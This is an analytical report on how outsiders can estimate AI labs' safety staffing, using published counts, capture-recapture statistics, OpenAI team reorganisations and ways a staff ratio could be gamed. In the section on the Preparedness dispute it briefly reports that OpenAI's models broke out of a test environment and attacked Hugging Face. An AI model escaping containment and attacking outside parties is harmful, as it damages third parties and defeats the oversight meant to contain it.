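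The safety count includes people outside the labs, which makes safety look better staffed than it is at the labs. The other count includes employees who don't do capabilities research, which makes safety look worse staffed relative to that research. These errors may partly cancel out by chance.

The note also estimates that there is at most one safety researcher for every 300 AI researchers and engineers in the world. This is a better comparison in principle, because both sides are worldwide and exclude salespeople. But the number of AI researchers and engineers comes from a report by the Chinese company Tencent that appeared in the press in 2018. The note says that the report doesn't explain its method and that the ratio has probably changed since. A campaigner could use this ratio to convey that the field is small, but not to judge any particular lab.

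### What the counts can support

| Date | Source | Who was counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Olson, via Mentat | Full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI; "safety" undefined | Undisclosed | About 373 of more than 11,000 (3.4%) |
| By March 2026 | Unnamed reports, via Mentat | Safety staff, undefined | Unknown | OpenAI about 200; xAI two or three |
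| September 2025 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams | Websites, LinkedIn and publications, then a guess | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5; about 600 in the world |
| September 2025 | McAleese | Non-technical safety staff, such as governance | Websites and a guessed fraction of staff | OpenAI 10, Google DeepMind 10; about 500 in the world |
| August 2024 | Kokotajlo, via Goldman | OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | A former employee's estimate | Down from about 30 to about 16 |
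| October 2022 | Benaich and Hogarth | Safety researchers at large AI labs | Estimate | 300, up from under 100 in 2021 |
| 2022 | McAleese | Safety staff worldwide | Estimate | 300 technical, 100 non-technical |

The table suggests that each of the leading labs had roughly tens of safety staff in 2024 and 2025, on something like the narrow count. On a broader definition, the largest safety staff was probably in the low hundreds by early 2026. The share of all employees ranges from about 0.5%, based on McAleese's count of 15 people at OpenAI when it had about 3,000 employees, to about 4.5%, based on the reported 200 out of 4,500. No count in the table reaches 10% of a leading lab's employees. But none is clearly a wide count, and a lab that included its security and policy enforcement staff might reach 10%.

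Rankings are much less reliable, and too weak for a campaign to use, because one reader's comment or one unsourced number can change them. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* describes a common belief that Anthropic devotes the most resources to making AI go well, with DeepMind and OpenAI tied behind it. McAleese's figures also put Anthropic first, but DeepMind would match or overtake it if the reader who thought DeepMind had more than 40 safety staff was right. If the reported 200 is part of Olson's total, OpenAI moves from third place to first.

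xAI's place at the bottom of the ranking is a little more certain. Even if the report on xAI missed nine out of ten of its safety staff, the company would have at most 30, far below 200. That comparison assumes that the xAI and OpenAI figures cover the same kinds of work, which nobody has shown. But 30 would be twice McAleese's figure for OpenAI on the narrow count.

Trends are only worth quoting within a single source. Safety staffing did not collapse and recover between 2022 and 2026, although the table's counts from different sources go from 300 safety researchers at large labs in 2022 to 90 at four labs in 2025 and 373 at a slightly different four in 2026. The fall from 30 to 16 in Kokotajlo's figures is the most useful trend in the table, because one person applied one idea of safety work to one company, and many of the people who left are named.

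A campaigner can fairly say that, by one columnist's rough estimate, safety staff made up about 3% of employees at four leading labs in early 2026, as long as they add that the columnist didn't define "safety". Nobody in the table counted capabilities staff, so any published safety-to-capabilities ratio relies on an invented capabilities figure.

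## Estimating a lab's safety staff from public traces

No lab publishes a count of its safety staff, so outsiders have to build one from the names that labs and their employees put online. The procedure is to choose a definition of safety staff and a date for the count, list the names from each source separately, merge the lists, estimate how many people are missing from all of them, and publish a range.

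An outsider has to be able to apply the definition to someone they have never met. For the middle count, a workable test is whether the person's stated team or job fits the definition or, if they state neither, whether most of their publications from the past 18 months do. The count should be for a recent date, because profiles and team pages show who works at a lab now, and reconstructing last year's staff from archived copies is much harder. Each entry needs a name, a source, the date of the evidence and the reason for counting the person. A second person can then classify the same names to measure how often two careful people disagree. The names can stay private, since publishing a list of junior employees would add little to the argument and might bring them unwelcome attention.

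### What each source catches and misses

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) ranks web pages listing an organisation's researchers as its most reliable source, followed by asking people who work there, collecting publications and posts, and using LinkedIn's figures for total employees. This ranking suits non-profits better than frontier labs, which rarely list a whole team publicly.

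Safety papers are the best place to start counting a lab's safety staff, because each paper ties names to a piece of work and a date. Papers miss most of the engineers who build safeguards and the people who run tests. Labs also have a good reason to keep some safety research private, since a paper explaining a safeguard can help people get around it. A count made from papers therefore tends to be too low, especially for the middle count. It can also be too high if the counter copies whole author lists, because many authors work elsewhere. At three large machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, 107 safety papers had at least one Google DeepMind author, but by one classification DeepMind led only 42 of them.

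Credits for a whole model include more kinds of staff. In 2024, OpenAI published credits for o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, with 70 names under safety headings. These headings cover research, infrastructure, tests for dangerous abilities, red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and leadership. But 17 of the 70 also appear under research on the model or its overall leadership, so a reasonable count could be anywhere from 53 to 70. Even 53 is far above the 16 or so people Kokotajlo counted at OpenAI that year, which supports the explanation that he used a much narrower definition. Credits can also include people who have left. The o1 page lists Ilya Sutskever as a foundational contributor, though he left OpenAI months before the model came out.

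Contributor credits have become less useful as a source. The system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's July 2026 report on the model's tests and safeguards, runs to about 80 pages but has no list of contributors. A count based on credits alone would show OpenAI's safety staff falling from 70 to zero. The card cites safety papers by OpenAI staff, but each author's employer needs checking. One of those papers, on monitoring models' reasoning, lists as co-authors Anca Dragan, who works at Google, and Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before.

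A count based on professional profiles includes engineers, policy staff and recent hires who haven't published anything. It misses people who have no profile, people whose titles are too vague to classify, and some researchers who work almost entirely on safety but don't describe themselves that way. It also wrongly includes people who have left the lab but haven't updated their profiles. The count of safety staff is probably too low overall, since vague titles are more common than false ones, but this is a guess.

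Team pages are accurate about the people they show, but most labs show only a few. Reviews of the safety field are a convenient substitute. One lists researchers for several labs but leaves the staff-number column blank for every lab, and its xAI entry includes an adviser. Counts from either source tend to be too low, although they can still include people who have recently left.

Job advertisements don't name staff, so they can't add anyone to the merged list, but they can reveal teams and job titles to search for elsewhere. They can also make a team look larger or smaller than it is. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles might be large and growing, or might not exist yet. According to *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's analysis of the careers pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, OpenAI had an alignment team with no public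 openings. The analysis grouped AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering together, so its safety figures are closest to a wide count.

Trends in advertisements are almost as hard to interpret. In *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours noticed fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over a year and more at Google DeepMind. OpenAI might have lost interest in safety hiring or filled its teams. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that employers often recruit experienced people without advertising.

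Current and former employees know things that no website shows, such as which members of a team really work on safety. Their count of their own team is valuable, but their figure for the whole company is usually an impression and may lean towards whatever they want to say about the company. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly, and current employees have reason to be careful after the three firings at OpenAI in autumn 2026. Showing an insider a finished range and asking whether it looks badly wrong may work better than asking for a number.

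### Merging the lists

Most of the work in merging entries is deciding whether two of them refer to the same person. The o1 credits list "Keren Gu-Lemberg" and "Keren GuLemberg", who are obviously the same person. They also list Sam Toizer and Sam Toyer, who might be two colleagues or one person with a misspelt name, so a counter has to look them up. Common names cause the opposite problem, because a counter can easily mistake two researchers called Wang for one person.

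The merged list gives the number of people for whom there is evidence. That number will be too low because some safety staff appear in none of the sources.

### Estimating who is missing

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, catch a second batch, and check how many have marks. The Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used this idea in 1896 to estimate the number of plaice, and the standard formula is now called the Lincoln–Petersen method. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* (Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues, 2016) explains that, for people, merging lists that identify each person serves the same purpose as marking. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease their records have missed.

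Suppose a list of safety staff from papers has 60 names, a list from profiles has 50, and 30 people are on both. The papers have therefore caught 30 of the 50 people on the second list, or 60%. If they caught the same proportion of everybody, then 60 names are 60% of the total, and the lab has 100 safety staff. As a formula:

*N* = (names on the first list × names on the second) / names on both = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

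The two lists contain 80 different people, because 30 of the 110 entries are duplicates. An estimated 20 more people are on neither list. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, a study of unreported deaths, calculates the number missing directly by multiplying the cases found only in the first source by those found only in the second, then dividing by those found in both. Here that is 30 × 20 / 30 = 20.

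Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes the estimate uncertain. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 89 to 125 for this example. The range is much wider relative to the estimate when the lists are short. Lists of 10 and 15 names with five in common give an estimate of 30 and a range of 22 to 65, so the method is of little use for a lab with a small safety team.

The assumptions are a bigger problem. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four: appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other, the matching must be correct, everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and nobody may join or leave the group. The study met the last condition because it counted deaths, but AI researchers often change jobs. If the counter leaves ten former employees on the list drawn from papers, that list has 70 names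 instead of 60, and the estimate rises to 70 × 50 / 30, or about 117. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If different spellings hide three of the 30 matches, the result is about 111.

The most likely error at an AI lab is an underestimate. Well-known researchers write papers, keep detailed profiles and give talks, so they tend to appear on every list, while an engineer who maintains a monitoring system may appear on none. The lists then overlap heavily because they draw on the same visible group, and someone counting staff wrongly concludes from the overlap that the lists include nearly everyone.

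For example, suppose the lab really has 150 safety staff, of whom 50 are well-known researchers and 100 are little-known engineers.

| Group | True number | On the first list | On the second list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 50 | 45 | 30 | 27 | 50 |
| Engineers | 100 | 15 | 20 | 3 | 100 |
| Everyone together | 150 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

The bottom row has the same 60, 50 and 30 as before, and the formula again gives 100, which is a third too low. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer, so a counter should split the lists by type of job where possible, as the French study did with characteristics such as age and region. But the engineers' estimate depends on only three people who appear on both lists. A fourth would have lowered it from 100 to 75.

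The counter can also create this error by searching for profiles using the names on safety papers, because the second list then partly copies the first. Searching by employer and job title, without looking at the papers, is better.

Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. If one contains mostly researchers and the other mostly safeguard engineers, a person on the first is less likely than average to be on the second. If the same two lists had only ten names in common, the estimate would be 300 safety staff. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* describes both errors and uses three rounds of data to try to correct for them statistically.

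Two lists alone can't show whether either error is present, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources. A third list of safety staff might come from conference talks. Suppose it has 40 names, with 28 also on the list from papers and 16 on the list from profiles. Comparing papers with talks gives an estimate of 86 staff, while comparing profiles with talks gives 125. The first estimate is probably lower because the same researchers write the papers and give the talks. A sensible response is to merge those two lists and compare the result with the profiles. The Bohol study did this with two sets of official records that depended heavily on each other, comparing the merged set with church records.

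More sophisticated methods reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Braeye and colleagues simulated populations of 5,000 patients, in which three surveillance systems each detected some of the patients, and tested five methods in eight scenarios. No method was unbiased in every scenario. In the most complicated one, methods that allowed for earlier detection affecting later detection came within 20 to 30% of the true number. Earlier reviewers had called the use of such methods in epidemiology an "act of faith". An AI lab is probably a harder case than the simulation, because a few dozen names provide much less data. No method can detect a group of people who never appear on any list.

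### From an estimate to a range

For the lab in the first example, the lower end of the range is 80, the number of names the counter has. The upper end takes more judgement. If the estimate of 100 is 30% too low, the true number is about 143, so 140 is a reasonable limit, though the lab with 100 little-known engineers would have exceeded it.

The total number of researchers is uncertain too. Suppose outside evidence puts it between 900 and 1,100, including safety staff. The safety share could then be anywhere from 7% (80 out of 1,100) to 16% (140 out of 900). Estimates this imprecise can't show whether the share has risen from 9% to 10%. In a lab of 1,000 researchers, that rise is ten people, and the range for safety staff alone is 60 people wide.

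Both extremes are unlikely to occur together. The safety count is 110, give or take 27%, and the total is 1,000, give or take 10%. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine to about 29% (the square root of the sum of their squares). The share is then 11%, give or take three percentage points, which is still too imprecise to detect a change of one point. The errors may also be related, because a counter who can't find engineers with few public traces will tend to miss them in both numbers.

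With a fixed definition, changes in the count are more reliable than the count itself, but only if the method misses the same proportion of people each year. If a counter finds 70% of a lab's safety staff both times, a rise from 70 names to 84 correctly shows growth of 20%, even though both counts are too low. But the proportion can change without warning, as it would have for anyone who relied on OpenAI's model credits. A counter should report how many names came from each source each year. If a fall in the total comes entirely from one source that has stopped naming people, it is not evidence of a change in staffing.

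### Counting publications instead of people

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimated the share of each lab's publications that were about safety, which doesn't require identifying anyone. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts went back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but the DeepMind index began only in 2023. Finke gave only the titles to one of Google's Gemini language models, which estimated how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then converted each safety estimate to a yes or no and fitted a curve showing how each lab's safety share changed over time.

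The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell clearly, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank OpenAI equal to Anthropic. The evidence for a ranking is weak, though, because the labs' error ranges overlapped or nearly did. Finke also offered an innocent explanation for Anthropic's fall, that the people behind products such as its coding tool, Claude Code, had started to publish more.

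A reader then noticed that the study had probably missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, because they appear only on a separate alignment blog. The reader listed 15 examples, compiled by a language model, including a joint safety evaluation with OpenAI and work on whether models' written reasoning is faithful. Several were from 2025, so leaving them out would make the decline look steeper than it was. If, say, 10 of 30 Anthropic posts in a year were about safety, adding 10 missing safety posts would raise the share from 33% to 50%. Finke agreed to include the alignment blog in a second version.

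The study also gave every item equal weight, though an announcement on a company's front page and a paper in an index represent very different amounts of work. OpenAI also seems to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does. Finke thought the DeepMind figure was the closest of the three to the true share of researchers' time, because it was based on papers. It would be better to weight by authors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* did this by crediting each institution with its share of a paper's authors. By that measure, 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025 (20%) were about safety and reliability, compared with 14% of academic papers.

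Labs keep most of their capabilities research private, which raises the safety share of what they publish, so we can't conclude from that share that companies care more about safety than universities do. One of Finke's critics therefore argued that only non-public data could answer the question, though Finke had expected successful capabilities results to appear after about six months.

Differences in publication rates could greatly distort an estimate based on papers. Suppose a lab has 140 safety staff and 460 capabilities staff, and publishes one paper a year for every two safety staff but only one for every 20 capabilities staff. It will publish 70 safety papers and 23 capabilities papers, so safety will make up 75% of its publications but only 23% of its research staff. If the lab keeps half of its safety papers private, the safety share of its publications falls to 60%, even though its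 staffing hasn't changed.

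## Following the count when teams are renamed, merged or dissolved

Counting the members of named teams is the quickest way to track a lab's safety staff from year to year, but it stops working when the lab reorganises. OpenAI has closed or merged safety teams at least four times since May 2024. Each time, outsiders lost track of staff who may have continued the same work.

### What a reorganisation does to the number

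A lab can rename a team, merge it into a larger unit, spread its members across other teams, or close it as people leave. It can also keep the name and give the team different work. Several of these changes often happen at once, but each affects the count differently.

| Change | Count of the named team | The safety work |
|---|---|---|
| The lab renames the team | Falls to zero under the old name | Carries on as before |
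| The lab merges it into a larger unit | Falls to zero, or jumps if someone counts the whole unit | Carries on under a manager who also has other goals |
| The lab spreads its members across other teams | Falls to zero | Carries on in pieces, and some people pick up other duties |
| The lab closes it as people leave | Falls to zero | Partly stops |
| The lab keeps the name but changes the task | Stays the same | May stop completely |

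If staff are counted by team name, renaming a safety team reduces its count to zero, even if the same people are still doing the same work. The count also stays the same if a team keeps its name but stops working on safety. This second error is worse, because a count of zero at least prompts people to ask questions.

Mergers can make the safety count too low or too high. If a lab moves 40 safety staff into a research group of 200 and calls the result "Research and Safety", a careless counter could report 0 safety staff or 240.

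### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and pledged computing power for the work. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. Accounts of what happened to the team differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* says OpenAI co-founder John Schulman was to take over the team. But 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, says OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other research teams.

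Nobody has published how many people moved, but we can partly reconstruct how many left. The Decoder named seven safety employees who had left since November 2023, and Fortune named ten in August 2024. Sutskever and Leike are on both lists, so the lists contain 15 different people, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI dismissed over alleged leaks. The total of 15 is close to the loss of about 14 that Kokotajlo's estimate implies, but some of the 15 may not have been among the people Kokotajlo counted, and hiring or internal moves would also have changed the headcount.

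Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, so OpenAI lost their safety work but the field did not. Each move between labs counts twice when the two are compared, because one lab loses a person and the other gains one. If two labs have 30 safety staff each and five people move from one to the other, the difference becomes ten, although the total number of safety researchers is unchanged.

OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team. Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced this in October 2024 along with his own departure. The team had worked on policies to prepare the company and society for very capable AI, so it belonged only in the wide count. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team's economic researchers moved to the company's new chief economist, and that Brundage did not specify where the others went. Anyone who had counted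 the economists because of their team's name would probably drop them after the move, even if they were still writing the same papers.

Meyer writes that Brundage's job once covered methods for safety testing and research on current AI governance, but by the end covered only preparation for a possible superhuman AI. Brundage would have counted as one safety employee throughout, so the headcount would not have shown the change. The job may have been just as valuable at the end, but someone else was needed for the earlier tasks.

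OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Gizmodo described the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment. The shared word "alignment" is weak evidence for that, and a counter would have to check what the seven people did before including them in the narrow count. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned that July. A counter would have found him still employed in May, in a job that is hard to classify, and would have had to record another departure by August.

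The largest merger came in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of Vice President of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Glaese was already head of alignment, but may have stopped counting as safety staff in the new role, under the rule that excludes executives in charge of both safety and capabilities.

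Heidecke was one of several senior people who left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Only Heidecke clearly belonged in the middle count, so it would be wrong to subtract all four from it. Agarwal may have belonged there too, depending on the role by then. Bakalar fits the wide count at best, and Achiam, as chief futurist, doesn't obviously fit any of the three.

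Other labs have reorganised too, though with less public argument. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to the group that built its generative AI products. It said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company, but an outsider could not check this without knowing who they were. In February 2024, Google DeepMind announced an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, which combined existing safety teams with some new ones. A count by team name would have shown a large increase that day, but much of it would have been people who already worked there. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes OpenAI's disputes of 2024 as part of a familiar pattern, following similar disputes at Meta, Google and Twitter, which had all hired idealistic people to build safeguards.

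### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff within existing teams. In its denial, OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, concluded that this arrangement was not in dispute. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web published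 Constantin's article before asking OpenAI for comment, which the outlet later admitted was a mistake.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a team is. OpenAI has a reasonable case that Preparedness was still a team if a team is a set of people who do related work and answer to the same executive. But if a team must have its own head and members, OpenAI's statement doesn't establish that Preparedness still was one, because it doesn't name a head or give the number of members.

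The history makes the word "disbanded" even harder to apply. In April 2025, more than a year before the dispute, OpenAI told a reporter that several teams now shared the preparedness work, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The team had also lost two leaders by then. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and the next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later moved to a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change at the time. So the name "Preparedness" may have covered a scattered group for over a year before anyone reported its end. Someone who counted only by team name would have recorded no change in 2025 and a collapse in 2026, and might have dated the change wrongly.

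Constantin noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team now had the whole picture. A headcount doesn't show that loss. Suppose a team of 30 has 12 people working on biological and chemical risks, 12 on cyber risks and 6 on self-improvement. The lab moves each group into a different research team, and all 30 continue the same tests. The middle count stays at 30. Then a new model scores slightly below the danger limit in all three areas. Each group reports an acceptable result, and nobody is responsible for checking whether a model that is fairly good at both hacking and biology is more dangerous than either result implies.

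OpenAI could answer that Jain has that job, because all the leaders report to the same head of safety. That answer is fair if Jain has the time, staff and authority to question three sets of results before a launch, but weaker if the leaders merely send Jain their conclusions. The public statements don't show which is closer to the truth.

The timing attracted suspicion because a few weeks earlier OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because OpenAI was streamlining before a planned sale of shares. Heidecke, whose work had included the preparedness tests, also left at the end of July. None of this shows why OpenAI made the change. A company might split up a team to weaken it, or because an incident had convinced managers that the people running dangerous tests should work more closely with the people training the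 models.

### Losing people who work across teams

Once a lab has spread its safety work over many teams, the people who connect those teams matter more than you would expect from how few they are. OpenAI lost at least three such people around the start of October 2026.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson had helped draft the company's preparedness framework, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay for the Atlantic, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and holds models back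 when it needs to.

The other two were among the three researchers OpenAI fired that autumn. Mikita Balesni worked across the company on its commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. Tomek Korbak dealt with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job. OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

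Outsiders can't tell whose account of the firings is right, but the count is the same either way. Robinson and the three fired researchers made up about 2% of the roughly 200 safety staff that OpenAI reportedly had in the spring. The company could replace them within months, which would return the count to its earlier level. But a new employee would need time to learn what Robinson had learned from 12 launches, and outside evaluators would have to get used to a new contact or might not have one. After departures like these, it is more useful to find out who took over the tasks than how many people are left.

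### Whether safety staff should have their own team

An OpenAI spokesperson defended the July merger to Business Insider by saying that people need to know what a model can do to make good safety decisions, and need to know the safety implications to make good research decisions, according to 金融界. Mark Chen, the research chief, gave a more practical reason, saying that training models faster and releasing them sooner had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

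This argument is serious because a separate team that first sees a model shortly before launch can do little except approve it or try to stop it. Meyer reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o for safety before its launch in 2024. A safety researcher who works with the people training the model might notice a problem months earlier, when it is easier to fix. Gizmodo offers a similarly generous reading, that the industry is still immature and the points where a lab needs safety work keep moving. It also notes that there is no direct evidence for the less generous reading, that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

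Critics worry more about who has the final say. After the merger, OpenAI's safety teams reported to Glaese, who reported to Chen. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, published in the newsletter aidatumpoint, argues that this structure matters more than whether Heidecke was the fifth or the sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years. The executive responsible for training models faster also oversees the people who might ask for a delay. A safety team with its own reporting line to the chief executive or the board can at least take a disagreement to someone who doesn't run the research schedule.

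Much of the disagreement is about what safety staff lack. A lab should put them inside research teams if they mainly lack early knowledge of what the models can do, but that could make things worse if they mainly lack the power to delay a launch. OpenAI's record suggests that a separate team is not enough. Superalignment had its own name, two prominent leaders and a promise of resources, and Leike still left saying that products had come first. A lab could also place most safety staff in research teams and keep a small separate group that can see every result and delay a release. Whether that would work presumably depends on how often the group used its power and what happened to it afterwards.

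People who count staff should admit a bias toward treating every merger as a loss, because separate teams are far easier to count. It is fair to complain that a merger makes a lab less transparent, but a merger isn't evidence that the lab does less safety work.

### Following named people

The remedy is to follow people instead of teams. Before a reorganisation, or as soon as possible after one, the counter starts from the merged list of names from papers, credits and profiles, and freezes a list of everyone known to have been on the team. Some months later, the counter looks up each person and records whether they still do safety work at the lab, do something else there, or have left.

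Suppose a lab dissolves a safety team of 40. Twelve people leave the company, 18 continue safety work on other teams, and 10 move to product work. There are now three possible counts of the lab's safety staff.

| Count | Who is in it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Team count | People still on the named team | 0 |
| Retention count | People from the team who still work at the lab | 28 |
| Work count | People from the team who still do safety work at the lab | 18 |

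A critic can truthfully say that the lab has eliminated a safety team of 40, and the lab can truthfully reply that 70% of the team still works there. The work count is the one that bears on safety, and by that count 45% of the team is still doing the job. The retention count is too generous because it includes people who have moved to other work. For example, Mądry and Candela both stayed at OpenAI after leading Preparedness, but work on reasoning or healthcare would not normally count as safety work.

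The choice of count also changes the safety share of the whole lab. The invented lab has 600 people on frontier models, with 140 in the middle count and 460 working on capabilities. Suppose the team of 40 was among the 140. If the 10 who moved to products now make frontier models more useful, they count as capabilities staff, and the lab has 118 safety staff out of 588, or 20%, down from 23%. Dropping the whole team would give 17%, and counting everyone who stayed would give 22%. The safety-to-capabilities ratio goes from about 1 to 3.3 to about 1 to 4, partly because those 10 people move from the safety count to the capabilities count.

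An outsider can rarely find out what happened to all 40 people. Suppose the counter can establish that 10 have left, 11 still do safety work and 7 work on products, but can't classify the other 12. The work count is then between 11 and 23, and the retention count between 18 and 30. Even these wide ranges rule out both the critic's zero and any claim that the whole team is still at work.

A new paper is weaker evidence of current work than it seems, because research often appears months after it is finished. A safety paper published in the autumn may describe work from before a summer reorganisation. Out-of-date profiles cause a similar delay, and both make the work count too high at first. Checking again after three and twelve months would catch most corrections, as well as people like Achiam who accept a new job and then leave.

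The 18 may also do less safety work than before. If they now spend half their time on requests from product managers, their safety work amounts to 9 full-time equivalents. A count by main job would mostly miss this drop.

Well-known people are the easiest to follow. 金融界 lists eight leaders who left OpenAI's safety teams over about two years, and such lists are useful evidence of turnover at the top. They are weak evidence of how many safety staff there are, because eight leaders could leave while the teams under them doubled in size. A counter should therefore not write only about the famous departures, and should put most of the effort into tracking engineers who don't appear in the news.

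A fixed list of names leaves out everyone who joins later. If the invented lab hires 22 new safety staff, its middle count returns to 140, although only 18 of the original 40 are still doing the work. Publishing either figure alone would be misleading, because the full count gives the size of the safety staff and the list shows how much experience the lab has kept.

### Questions to ask after a reorganisation

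A company can answer many of the open points in an afternoon, if it wants to. The numbers in its answer should add up to the size of the old team, as 12, 18 and 10 add up to 40. "Most of the team is still here" gives only the retention count. These are the questions most worth asking:

- How many people were on the team the day before the change, and how many of them still work at the company?
- How many of those spend most of their time on safety work now, and on which teams?
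- Which of the old team's tasks have a new owner, and which has the company stopped?
- Did any other safety team keep its name but take on different work?
- Who sees the test results for every kind of risk before a launch, and how many people help to check them?
- Who can delay a launch over a safety concern, and who is that person's boss?
- When did someone last use that power, and for which model? OpenAI says that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", so it should have examples.
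- How many safety staff has the company hired since the change, and would they all have qualified under the definition it used before?
- Are the people who left free to describe what happened? In 2024 former OpenAI employees risked losing valuable shares if they broke their confidentiality agreements, according to The Decoder, though OpenAI said it had not cancelled anyone's shares for refusing to sign. A company's answers are worth more if the people who used to do the work can contradict them.

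## How a staff ratio can be gamed, compared with shares of compute and budget

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees: 100 safety staff, 900 capabilities staff and 1,000 others, such as salespeople, recruiters and accountants. Its safety share is 5%, and a regulator tells it to reach 10%. The lab could hire about 111 more safety staff. It could also relabel 100 people it already employs, or move the 1,000 others into a subsidiary or onto contracts. All three methods raise the reported share to 10%, but only hiring brings in anyone new to work on safety.

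The lab starts with 100 safety staff out of 2,000 and needs 111 safety hires, rather than 100, to reach 10%, because each hire also raises the total (211 out of 2,111). The three routes affect the safety-to-capabilities ratio differently.

| Route | Safety share of all staff | Safety-to-capabilities ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 1 to 9 |
| Hire 111 safety staff | 10% | 1 to 4.3 |
| Relabel 100 capabilities staff | 10% | 1 to 4 |
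| Move 1,000 salespeople and other support staff | 10% | 1 to 9 |

Relabelling 100 capabilities staff as safety staff improves the ratio more than hiring 100 safety staff, because it also lowers the capabilities headcount by 100. Moving salespeople off the payroll doesn't change the ratio, which is a good reason to ask for both figures. But if the lab moves 500 capabilities staff and 500 others off the payroll, the ratio also becomes 1 to 4.

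### What each route costs and what outsiders see

If an employee costs $2,000 a working day, or about $500,000 a year, 111 hires would cost roughly $55 million a year, excluding compute. They would also be hard to find. McAleese estimated that there were about 600 technical safety researchers in the world, so one lab would be looking for the equivalent of nearly a fifth of them. Many of the hires would have to come from other fields, or from rival labs and non-profits, which would then have fewer safety researchers. Outsiders would see job advertisements, new profiles and, a year or so later, papers by unfamiliar names.

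A lab can relabel 100 people as safety staff at almost no financial cost by redrawing its organisation chart and giving them new titles. The main risk is that one of them tells a reporter. Outsiders would see the same change in titles if the lab had really moved 100 people into safety work, which can be a good idea. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023, it brought in researchers from other teams and argued that machine-learning experts new to alignment would be critical. Outsiders could tell the difference by tracking the work of the named people, but this takes months and fails for engineers who never publish. A lab that wanted to cheat would presumably start by relabelling those engineers, or people in dual-purpose jobs whose new titles it could defend.

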